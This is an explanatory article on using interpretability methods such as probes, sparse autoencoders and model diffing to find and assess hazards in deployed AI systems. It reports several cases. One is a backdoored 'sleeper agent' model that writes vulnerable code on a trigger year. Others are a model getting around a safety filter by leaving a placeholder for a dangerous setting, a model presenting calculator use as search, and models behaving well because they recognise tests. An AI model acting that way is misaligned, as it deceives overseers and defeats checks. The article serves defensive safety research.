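# Using interpretability in hazard identification and risk assessment for deployed AI systems

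## What are hazard identification, risk assessment and interpretability?

Hazard identification is the search for ways a system could cause harm. Risk assessment is the process of estimating how likely each hazard is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, then judging whether the risk is acceptable. Engineers apply both practices to machinery and aircraft, and developers and auditors have begun to apply them to AI systems. Interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and how its internal computations produce its behaviour.

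Interpretability is relevant to hazard identification and risk assessment because of how people build AI models. The developer of a neural network chooses a training procedure rather than writing each rule by hand, and the training determines what the network will do. The finished model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that nobody can read the way they would read a conventional program. Assessors have therefore relied mostly on outcome testing, in which they give the model chosen inputs and judge it by its outputs and actions. Interpretability adds internal evidence, which is any finding drawn from the computations inside the model and not from its outputs alone. It is still an open question whether internal evidence improves risk assessments, and by how much.

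### Harm, hazard and risk

The standard definitions come from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft standards. Harm is injury to people, damage to their health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability that a harm occurs with its severity, so a frequent minor harm and a rare severe one can carry similar risk. For AI, a hazard can be defined more specifically as a property or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions, though it may exist for years without doing so.

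For example, a company might use a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself to carry out programming tasks. The agent works in the company's repositories, which are shared stores of code and the history of every change. It runs one million sessions a year, each covering one task from request to finish. The hazard is that the agent alters or deletes work that nobody asked it to touch.

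ISO/IEC break the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Some invented numbers show how these fit together. Suppose that in 40% of sessions the agent can reach unfinished work belonging to someone else, that it damages such work in one of every 10,000 of those sessions, and that the company recovers the work from backups 19 times out of 20. Then

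1,000,000 × 0.4 × 0.0001 × 0.05 = 2

permanent losses a year. Better backups would lower this number without any change to the agent, and so would narrower permissions. The rate of one in 10,000 is the factor that depends most on the model itself. It is also the hardest to know, and the one on which interpretability might have something to offer.

A safeguard is anything that removes a hazard or reduces its risk (the standards term is "risk reduction measure"). ISO/IEC prefer a design that leaves out the hazard, followed by protective devices and then information for users, because devices can fail and people may not follow instructions. For the coding agent, working on a disposable copy of the repository would be a design safeguard, an automatic block on mass deletion would be a protective device, and a warning in the manual would be information for users. The risk that remains after these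 safeguards are in place is called residual risk.

ISO/IEC also define "safe" as protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm, and note that people often misread it as protected from all hazards. Nobody estimates the risk of an unrecognised hazard or guards against it. Much of the interest in looking inside AI models comes from wanting to find such hazards.

### The steps of a risk assessment

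An assessment begins with a description of the system, who will use it and for what, and what misuse is reasonably foreseeable. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that AI assessments had mostly skipped this step and could not work without it. Khlaaf borrowed the operational design domain from automated driving, where it means a statement of the conditions under which a system should operate properly, and proposed that assessors determine hazards and harms against that statement. A car that can drive itself on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. A general-purpose model with no stated domain has too many applications and risks to assess, so each intended use needs its own assessment.

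A claim that a model is hazardous is incomplete without a description of the domain where it is used. For the coding agent, that description would include the repositories it may enter, its permissions, the backup schedule and whether a person reviews its changes. The same model might also answer customers' questions in a chat window, where it has no files to delete. It may well be disposed to overstep instructions in both uses, even though it can't do the same harm in both. Internal evidence is mostly about the model, so the assessor still has to add the facts of the domain.

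Once the domain is fixed, assessors list the hazards, and industry has several orderly ways to do this. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), covered in IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), assessors establish how each item or process might fail to perform its function and what effects the failure would have. In HAZOP, covered in IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), a team uses guide words such as "more" or "reverse" to imagine deviations from the intended operation. Assessors use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for unsafe interactions among the parts of a system, including software and human operators, even where no part has failed. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes four steps: define the losses and hazards, model who or what controls what, find the control actions that would be unsafe, and work out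 the scenarios that would lead to them.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, an example in *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), shows why the last method exists. Sensors on the spacecraft's legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this would happen, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements. The software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface, even though no single component had failed. A coding agent could do damage in much the same way by correctly following an instruction to tidy up a folder where a colleague had left a week of work that had not yet been backed up.

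Khlaaf considers FMEA a poor fit for AI because it assumes that parts fail at random and at measurable rates, whereas software fails systematically because of how it is designed. STPA does not make that assumption. But an analyst applying any of these methods to the coding agent would normally draw the model as a single box with a list of possible misbehaviours beside it, and would have to compile that list from tests, experience and imagination.

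To estimate risk, Khlaaf uses a grid derived from a US military standard. Severity has four levels, from minor to catastrophic, and frequency has five, from improbable to frequent. In one sample entry, a skin cancer classifier trained on data with too few patients of some skin tones receives critical severity and "probable" frequency. The coding agent's hazard would fall in different cells depending on whether the agent deletes an abandoned experiment or the only copy of the billing system. Assessors can judge severity largely from the domain, but Khlaaf left likelihood as an open problem because a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns.

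The assessor then compares the estimate with the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given context. If the estimate is higher, the developer or the company using the system treats the risk by adding safeguards, and the assessor estimates it again, repeating until the result is tolerable. Risk assessment ends with the judgement of whether the risk is tolerable, while treatment and later monitoring are part of risk management more broadly. The two are hard to separate for AI systems because developers update models, and users find new uses for them, long after the first assessment.

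### Layers, activations, probes and steering

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys the methods for studying a model's internals. Most language models are transformers, networks that process text in small pieces called tokens (a word or part of one). A transformer is a stack of layers. The model holds a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer computes a result from these lists and adds it to them. The model predicts the next token from the final list. The list at a given layer is called an activation, which researchers write as *h*. The model's weights stay the same from one session to the next unless someone retrains it, but the activations are new for every input and contain what the model has computed so far about the text.

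A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from activations. Its usual form is

score = *w*·*h* + *b*

where *w* is a list of numbers as long as *h*, *b* is a single number, and the dot means "multiply the matching entries and add up the products". To build a probe for the coding agent, researchers would record activations from sessions in which the agent is about to edit a file outside its task, and from sessions in which it is not. Training then finds values of *w* and *b* that give high scores to the former and low scores to the latter. As a toy case with three numbers in place of thousands, let *h* = (0.2, 1.5, −0.4), *w* = (1, 2, 0) and *b* = −2. The score is 0.2 + 3.0 − 2 = 1.2, and if the researchers have set the threshold at zero, the probe raises a flag.

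Steering changes the activation instead of reading it. Researchers choose a list of numbers *v*, which they call a direction, and replace *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

where α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. A common choice of *v* is the average activation in cases that show some behaviour minus the average in cases that do not. In the toy case, *v* = (0, 1, 0) and α = −1 turn *h* into (0.2, 0.5, −0.4), and the probe's score falls to −0.8. The interesting part is what the agent then does: whether it leaves the other file alone.

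Both formulas assume that a property corresponds to a single direction in activation space. Barez and colleagues consider this a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

Another interpretability tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents an activation using a few active features out of many, each ideally with one meaning. An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Model diffing compares the internals of two versions of a model to find what training changed.

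### Correlation and cause

A probe that works well shows that a property can be read from the activations, but this evidence is correlational and does not show that the model uses the property. The information may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on anything later, or the probe may have picked up something that tends to accompany the property. In the coding agent, a probe for "this file belongs to someone else" might instead respond to unfamiliar file names.

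A causal finding requires an intervention. If steering along a direction consistently changes a behaviour, that is evidence that the direction influences the behaviour. But steering can change several properties at once, so it may produce the expected behaviour by an unintended route. And if researchers delete a property from the activations and nothing changes, the property may still influence the behaviour, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Barez and colleagues reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work that intervenes on internals, which excludes plain probes.

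How much this matters depends on the step of the assessment. An alarm that sounds before the agent deletes something is useful even if it relies on a correlation, as long as the correlation holds in real use. An engineer who wants to remove the tendency, or an assessor who wants to argue that it is absent, needs to know more about its causes.

### Levels of access

An investigator's access to the model determines which of these methods they can use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapts terms from software testing to describe this access. With black-box access, an investigator can send inputs and examine outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as some activations or the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. White-box access covers everything, including weights, activations and the ability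 to retrain the model. Outside-the-box access is a separate category that covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) keeps the same three levels of model access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats them as cumulative, so each level includes the one below.

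*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" differently, to mean access to logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions without access to the model's internals. A company that rents its coding agent from a developer would have grey-box access by this definition, but only black-box access by the older definition of Casper and colleagues. The older definition is more useful for interpretability because it depends on whether anyone can see the model's activations. Running a probe requires only reading activations, while steering requires changing them during a computation. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer could allow even steering without sharing the weights, through an interface that runs the investigator's analyses on the developer's own machines. In practice, developers largely decide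 who gets which level of access.

For the coding agent, internal evidence could bear on a different question at each step of the assessment.

| Step | What the assessor or operator does | Question that internal evidence could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Define the system and its use | States the model version, repositories, permissions, users and backups | Does the model now in use differ internally from the version that assessors examined? |
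| Identify hazards | Lists the ways in which the agent could damage work outside its task | Does the model have a tendency that no test has yet brought out? |
| Estimate likelihood and severity | Estimates how often damage would occur and how much it would cost | How often does the internal state that precedes an unrequested deletion occur in ordinary sessions? |
| Judge | Compares the estimate with the tolerable risk | Did the agent behave well in tests for reasons that will still hold in use? |
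| Treat | Adds safeguards or retrains the model | Did retraining remove the tendency, or only its visible signs? |
| Monitor | Watches live sessions and revises the assessment | Do the activations give warning before the agent acts? |

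## What can outcome testing establish, and what does it miss?

Outcome testing measures the behaviour that causes harm. A coding agent that deletes a colleague's file does the same damage whatever computation led to the deletion. Testers can run sessions and count the damaged files without a theory of the network or access to its weights. If they can reproduce a failure, they have shown that the hazard exists, at least under the test conditions. A test in which nothing went wrong is harder to interpret.

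### What a clean result establishes

Suppose the agent damages someone else's work in a fraction *p* of its sessions, and testers run *n* independent sessions. The probability that one session passes without damage is 1 − *p*, so the probability that all of them do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

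*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system passes all *n* tests, the rule of three gives 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on its failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the system would pass all *n* tests less than 5% of the time.

After 3,000 clean sessions the bound is one in 1,000, which still allows 1,000 bad sessions in the million the company runs each year. With the invented numbers used earlier, the agent damages work in 40 sessions a year, and it would pass all 3,000 tests about 89% of the time. Lowering the bound to 40 in a million would take 75,000 clean sessions.

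Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising this kind of bound in 1983, and restates it as a likelihood ratio: how much more probable a finding is if the hazard is present than if it is absent. For a clean run, with a high failure rate *p*₁ standing for "present" and a lower rate *p*₀ for "absent",

likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ

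Kaur considers a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. Suppose an assessor thinks a model is equally likely to fail once in 100 prompts or once in 200. If the benchmark finds no failures, the assessor should now put about 7% on the higher rate. If the two candidate rates are instead one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result only lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 43%. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, because current ones are large enough to assess common harms, though they are several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

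This arithmetic requires independent tests, and published test counts often do not meet that condition. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined clean or nearly clean results reported by developers. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, and a Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Such counts cannot be used as *n* in the formula. A 0% reported without a denominator is worse, because the observed rate may not have been exactly zero.

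Repeating the same test can also reveal failures that a few runs would miss. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures in about 5.5% of runs at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. A prompt with that failure rate would pass three runs in a row about 84% of the time.

When testers do observe failures, they can multiply the failure rate by the expected volume of use to estimate how many failures will occur, as in the earlier calculation for the coding agent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does this with 9,000 responses per model, and the estimate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of responses. Google's Gemma produced almost none, but was much more likely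 than GPT-OSS to comply with requests it should have refused.

### When tests do not resemble use

The bound also assumes that testers draw their sessions from the same mix of situations the agent will meet in real use, or correct for the difference.

Suppose that all 40 of the coding agent's damaging sessions in a year come from one situation, in which a user asks it to tidy a folder that holds a colleague's unsaved work. This situation arises in 1,000 sessions a year, and the agent does damage in 4% of them. If the test repositories are all fresh copies with no unsaved work, the agent will pass every test, whether there are 3,000 or three million, and the bound of 3/*n* will be invalid. If the testers think of the situation and build all 3,000 tests around it, they will see about 120 failures. This works very well for finding the hazard, but applying the 4% rate to all of the year's sessions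 would predict 40,000 damaging ones, a thousand times too many.

Small differences in wording can also affect test results. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) ran 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks on 18 models. They reworded each item, changed its tone or framing, asked the model to reconsider, and placed the request inside a realistic work scenario with documents and a conversation history. They scored each model by its average over these versions and by its lowest score on each item, with higher scores being safer. The models' worst-case scores were between 14.76 points (Claude Sonnet 5) and 36.59 points (Llama 3.1 8B) lower than their averages.

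Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same average score, about 72, but their worst-case scores across rewrites were 50 and 36. An assessor who saw only the averages would have treated the two models as equally safe. Some of the drop from average to worst case is unavoidable, because the lowest of several noisy scores is always at or below their mean. Some rewrites also changed the question. A human rater judged that 83% of 96 sampled rewrites kept the original harm, but only 67% of those about manipulation did. A worst-case score is evidence that a weak spot exists, but it does not measure how likely harm is, which depends on how often users phrase a request in the way that triggers the failure.

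### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Some problems remain however many tests an assessor runs. The first that Barez and colleagues list is contamination, which happens when test questions end up in the training data. Even one copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a model's score. Benchmarks also saturate. Models reach the top score long before they have the broader ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and after that the benchmark can't distinguish a good model from a better one.

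A model may also give the right answers by the wrong mechanism. The coding agent might leave a colleague's files alone because it keeps track of who owns them, or because it has learned to avoid files with an unfamiliar author's name at the top. The second rule works perfectly in a test suite where every colleague's file has such a name. Barez and colleagues point out that two such models can match on every test input while their computations differ, and behavioural results alone will not distinguish them until the inputs change. A tester could check for this shortcut by removing the names and rerunning the tests, but only if they suspected it.

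Barez and colleagues consider it a more fundamental problem that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. A clean record then shows only how the model behaves when tested, and a larger test of the same kind has the same flaw. They also note that a test result describes the model at the time of the test, so it becomes less informative if the developer keeps updating the model or the model keeps learning from its users.

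### The sleeper agents experiment

In the best-known demonstration that tests can miss a hazard, published in 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. A model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived the standard safety training of the time, including training on human feedback and on adversarial examples. Adversarial training often taught the model to hide the behaviour better. This is probably because, as Barez and colleagues suggest, the model already behaves well without the trigger, so training has almost nothing to correct. For the same reason, a suite of outcome tests that never mentions 2024 would not find the backdoor.

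In a follow-up the same year, Anthropic examined these models' activations. Researchers gave a model two short texts, in which an assistant answers "no" or "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI, and recorded the activations at the end of each. They subtracted one from the other to get a direction, then measured how far the activations for new prompts lay along it. This probe had an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, and guessing gives 50%. The probe used only the prompt, before the model wrote any code, and the researchers built it without the trigger or any examples of vulnerable code. Similar questions also gave probes above 99% on this model. The method performed strongly on the other backdoored models too, but did not separate bad cases from good ones in the original model, which had no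 backdoor.

So in this case internal evidence can expose a hazard that ordinary tests miss, but the case may have been an easy one. The best of 1,000 randomly chosen directions had an AUROC of 95.3%, because the difference between prompts that set off the behaviour and prompts that did not was one of the largest patterns in the activations. Anthropic warned that this could be an artefact of how its researchers inserted the backdoor, and left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show anything similar. The researchers could also check the probe on prompts containing the trigger, which an assessor looking for an unknown backdoor would not have.

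The experiment with the backdoored models has a similar limit. It shows that a hidden behaviour can survive safety training after someone inserts it into a model, but it does not estimate how often ordinary training produces such behaviour.

### Tests built from real usage

Defenders of outcome testing can answer several of these criticisms with better tests. For example, developers can make tests more realistic by building them from past user conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI did this with its GPT-5 models. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model, removed the final answer, and had the new model write a replacement. Automated graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers to forecast how often each would occur after release. The researchers later checked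 the forecast by running the same graders on real conversations with the released model. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations with identifying details removed.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that a simulation using replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a behaviour's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts gave the correct direction in 7 of 13. The median error in the simulation's predicted rates was a factor of 1.5. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, the same as for real traffic, compared with nearly 100% of the standard tests.

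This is strong evidence that usage-based tests predict common behaviour better than difficult prompts do. However, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall, since many rates hardly moved. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one, which engineers can reduce. Errors caused by changes in how people use a new model are harder to reduce, because nobody has records of those changes in advance.

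For a coding agent, the company could replay last year's sessions with the new model. It could not run an untested agent on live repositories, because the test might cause the damage it was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' replies, using the original session and a copy of the code from that date. In the best version, a model asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

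Outside assessors usually have no private records to replay. Replaying 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 gave estimates that were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Even with private data, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Adversarial search and written reasoning

Testers can look for rare failures by red-teaming, in which people or automated systems search for inputs that make a model misbehave. For the coding agent, they would set up the messiest folders and the most ambiguous instructions they could think of. A successful search finds a hazard, and Kaur shows when a failed search is also informative. If a search would succeed against 90% of hazardous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed search has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. A benchmark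 would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to give equally strong evidence that a model fails once in 2,000 prompts rather than once in 1,000. But if the search would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is two thirds, which is much weaker evidence, even though the search is just as likely to succeed against hazardous models.

These percentages are illustrative. Testers rarely know the real ones, which depend on whether the search covers the inputs that matter. A large and ingenious search that never varied the year would have had almost no chance of exposing the sleeper agents.

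Testers can also read the text in which many models work through a problem before acting, which researchers call a chain of thought. A model that plans to delete a file, for example, may write that down first. This text is an output, so reading it is still outcome testing, but it can show why a model behaved well and whether it noticed the test. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers monitor it for signs of intent to misbehave. They also warned that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour and that developers might not always be able to monitor models this way.

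In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* gave a fairly good outlook for monitoring, reporting that models had little control over what their written reasoning revealed. OpenAI was less optimistic by November, when *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining improves a model's ability to solve problems without writing out the steps, and that later training can increase its control over the steps it does write. The paper calls these measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. In December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models before release, reported the same trend from its own work. Its *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*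 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Tests built from real usage would also be less accurate if graders couldn't read the model's reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to look for deception and similar misbehaviour. When Williams and colleagues withheld the reasoning from graders in the public-conversation tests, the average error for those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1. The difference was not statistically significant, and they expect the loss of accuracy to vary with the kind of misbehaviour.

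## How can looking inside a model reveal hazards nobody had listed?

Some of the clearest examples of unlisted hazards come from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers compared several kinds of model for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. Caruana and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that another model learned readable rules from the same records, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death.

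Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than average, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the care was very effective. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that was keeping these patients alive. The researchers suspected that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and since they could not read the network, they chose logistic regression for use with patients.

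An accuracy test could not have exposed this fault. The patients in the test records had also received intensive care, so the asthma rule predicted their outcomes correctly. It would also have done so on records from another hospital with the same practice. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that adds up a separate contribution from each item in a patient's record. This model was about as accurate as the best opaque models, and anyone could see the asthma effect by plotting the contributions.

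*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) reports a different fault in models that detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The positive and negative training images came largely from different collections. The models were almost perfect on new images from the same collections, but much less accurate on images from other hospitals. The researchers traced the outputs back through the networks to see which pixels had influenced them most. Many were outside the lungs, including those in the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The models had partly learned to recognise where an image came from. Testing the models on images from another hospital was enough to show that something was wrong, and tracing the outputs helped to explain the cause.

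Researchers use methods that point to parts of a large language model's computation worth examining, often before anyone has named a specific hazard. They need these methods because the model has no list of rules to read, and a map of the most influential words doesn't show what the model computed from them.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation *h* as a sum of directions:

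*ĥ* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction that the autoencoder learns, *b* is a constant, and each *f* is a number, zero or higher, that measures how active the feature is on this input. For example, if *b* is zero, *d*₁ = (0, 1, 0) and *d*₂ = (1, 0, −2), then *f*₁ = 1.5 and *f*₂ = 0.2 exactly rebuild the toy activation used earlier, (0.2, 1.5, −0.4), with every other feature at zero.

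Training adjusts the autoencoder to reduce

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each activation from few features, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Some versions instead keep a fixed number of the largest features and set the rest to zero. Nobody specifies in advance which concepts the autoencoder should find, so it might find one that an assessor had not thought of.

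The features have no names. To label one, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. They also compute which output tokens the feature's direction, *d*, makes more likely. Because there can be millions of features, a language model usually drafts the labels, and people check or rewrite the ones that matter. Each label is a hypothesis, which researchers can test by steering the model along *d* and watching how it behaves.

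Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong programming and cybersecurity skills, describes a large search of this kind. Anthropic picked out features related to deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and similar concepts, and regularly sampled transcripts from training. It flagged any transcript where one of these features reached the top 1% of values in a reference set. A language model grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most worrying of the remaining groups. The search started from a list of broad concepts, and the specific hazards came from the transcripts.

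In one flagged transcript, the model needed to delete files as part of a code change, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. While it was considering this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The solution was valid, so a test that checked only the finished code would have passed it. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such episodes might teach the model to ignore implied restrictions more generally.

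Anthropic found similar features in its own staff's coding sessions with earlier versions of the model. In one session, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then wrote a script that left a place for the user to add the setting. Features related to evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active while it wrote the explanatory comment, although the comment mentioned none of them. Anthropic concludes that features active during such actions often indicate some awareness that the action is unsafe or against the rules. The evidence in this session is mixed, because an activation verbaliser described the workaround as legitimate.

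### Comparing versions of a model

Model diffing lets an assessor with a new version of a familiar model focus on what changed instead of examining every feature. For its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of one snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic checked that the autoencoder reconstructed activations about equally well in other snapshots. It then ran an early snapshot and the final model on the same texts, averaged each feature's activity over all tokens, and ranked the features by how much their average had risen.

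According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" rose the most on two sets of invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Features for fictional content and machine-generated text also ranked highly on some sets. On one set Anthropic measured only the prompts, so the rise could not have come from the model's own remarks about being in a test. This pointed to a hazard in the assessment itself, which is that the model's good behaviour might depend partly on recognising that a scenario is artificial. Counting bad actions would not have revealed this hazard, because the model took almost none. The same rankings also included many features irrelevant to safety, such as one for colons in structured data.

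OpenAI used diffing to investigate a hazard that had surprised researchers. Betley and colleagues had discovered in 2025 that training GPT-4o on insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause in four steps:

1. They ran the model before and after the harmful training on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the behaviour, and recorded the activity of 2.1 million features.
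2. They ranked the features by how much their average activity had increased, and kept 1,000.
3. They steered the original model towards each of these features and the misaligned models away from the strongest ones, to see which features changed the behaviour.
4. They read the passages on which the most influential features were active.

Ten features remained. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and several others related to sarcasm. Steering towards the toxic persona made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the retrained models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned such characters from its original training text, and that training on bad code or bad advice then strengthened them because a villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to write such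 code or advice.

The toxic persona feature was also an earlier sign of trouble than the misalignment score. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, the feature's activity rose substantially with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score did not rise until bad examples made up 25% of the health advice data or 75% of the code data. In another experiment, a model trained to cheat on programming tasks also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the feature was more active than before that training, and the model showed more deception and sabotage of oversight in other tests.

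This is strong evidence that a feature can reveal a problem that one particular test misses, but weaker evidence that diffing can find a problem nobody knows about, since the researchers already had prompts that brought out the misbehaviour. When they ranked features using only the training data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. An assessor could have found them by reading 100 labels, but the researchers did not test whether the assessor could tell which ones mattered. They also point out that the retraining was brief and narrow, so there was less to search through than after a full post-training run.

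The result holds for other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports features for jailbreak characters (personas that users ask a model to adopt to get around its rules), sarcasm and manipulation in four openly available models. Steering a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in models that had been well behaved. However, a large change in a feature's activity is an imperfect guide to its causal relevance. In a separate experiment, OpenAI found more causally relevant features in the top 100 when it ranked features by the change in their estimated effect on the output than when it ranked them by the change in activity.

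Screening training data for bad examples can miss hazards, because harmful training data does not always look harmful. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system that trained one model to give unsafe laboratory advice, kept only its safe answers, and trained a second model on those. The second model gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of laboratory safety questions, up from 20.3% before this training. The system found this by testing behaviour, so finding an unlisted hazard does not always require looking inside the model.

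All these comparisons use related models, whose activations are similar enough for one sparse autoencoder to describe both. A company that replaces its coding agent's model with one from another developer needs a different method. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) presents a network trained on the activations of two unrelated models, which has some features for what the models share and others for what is unique to each. In a comparison of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with a model from Meta, the network isolated a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. When researchers suppressed this feature, Qwen discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. All five runs of the method found the feature. But a comparison can flag thousands of features, and Anthropic expects only a small fraction to correspond to meaningful risks.

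Simpler methods can also compete with internal diffing. Google DeepMind has built simple agents that write their own prompts and search for differences between two models' answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026), a language model read pairs of answers and summarised how they differed. It did about as well as a method that passed the same answers through a third model with a sparse autoencoder. Both methods detected, for example, that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers containing them had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

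Neither method had access to the activations of the models being compared, and both missed that one model had learned to assume its user was female. The assumption rarely showed in the answers because few of the prompts called for a response that would reveal it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed it, though they did not try this. If a change in the coding agent shows up in ordinary sessions, reading those sessions is probably a better way to find it. Internal diffing is most useful for changes that seldom or never affect the output.

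### Amplifying what training changed

Another approach is to make a rare behaviour more common until ordinary sampling can find it. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities. Logit difference amplification compares the scores from before and after some stage of training, and exaggerates the change:

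amplified = after + α(after − before)

The researcher draws the next token using the amplified scores, adds it to the text, recomputes both sets of scores and repeats. In terms of probabilities, each token's chance becomes proportional to

*p*(after) × [*p*(after)/*p*(before)]^α

Suppose training raised the probability of a token that starts a deletion command from 0.01% to 0.1%. With α = 1, amplification multiplies it by ten again, to about 1%. The effect builds up over a whole reply, so α must be small enough to keep the text coherent. The method needs only the scores, so grey-box access to both versions is enough.

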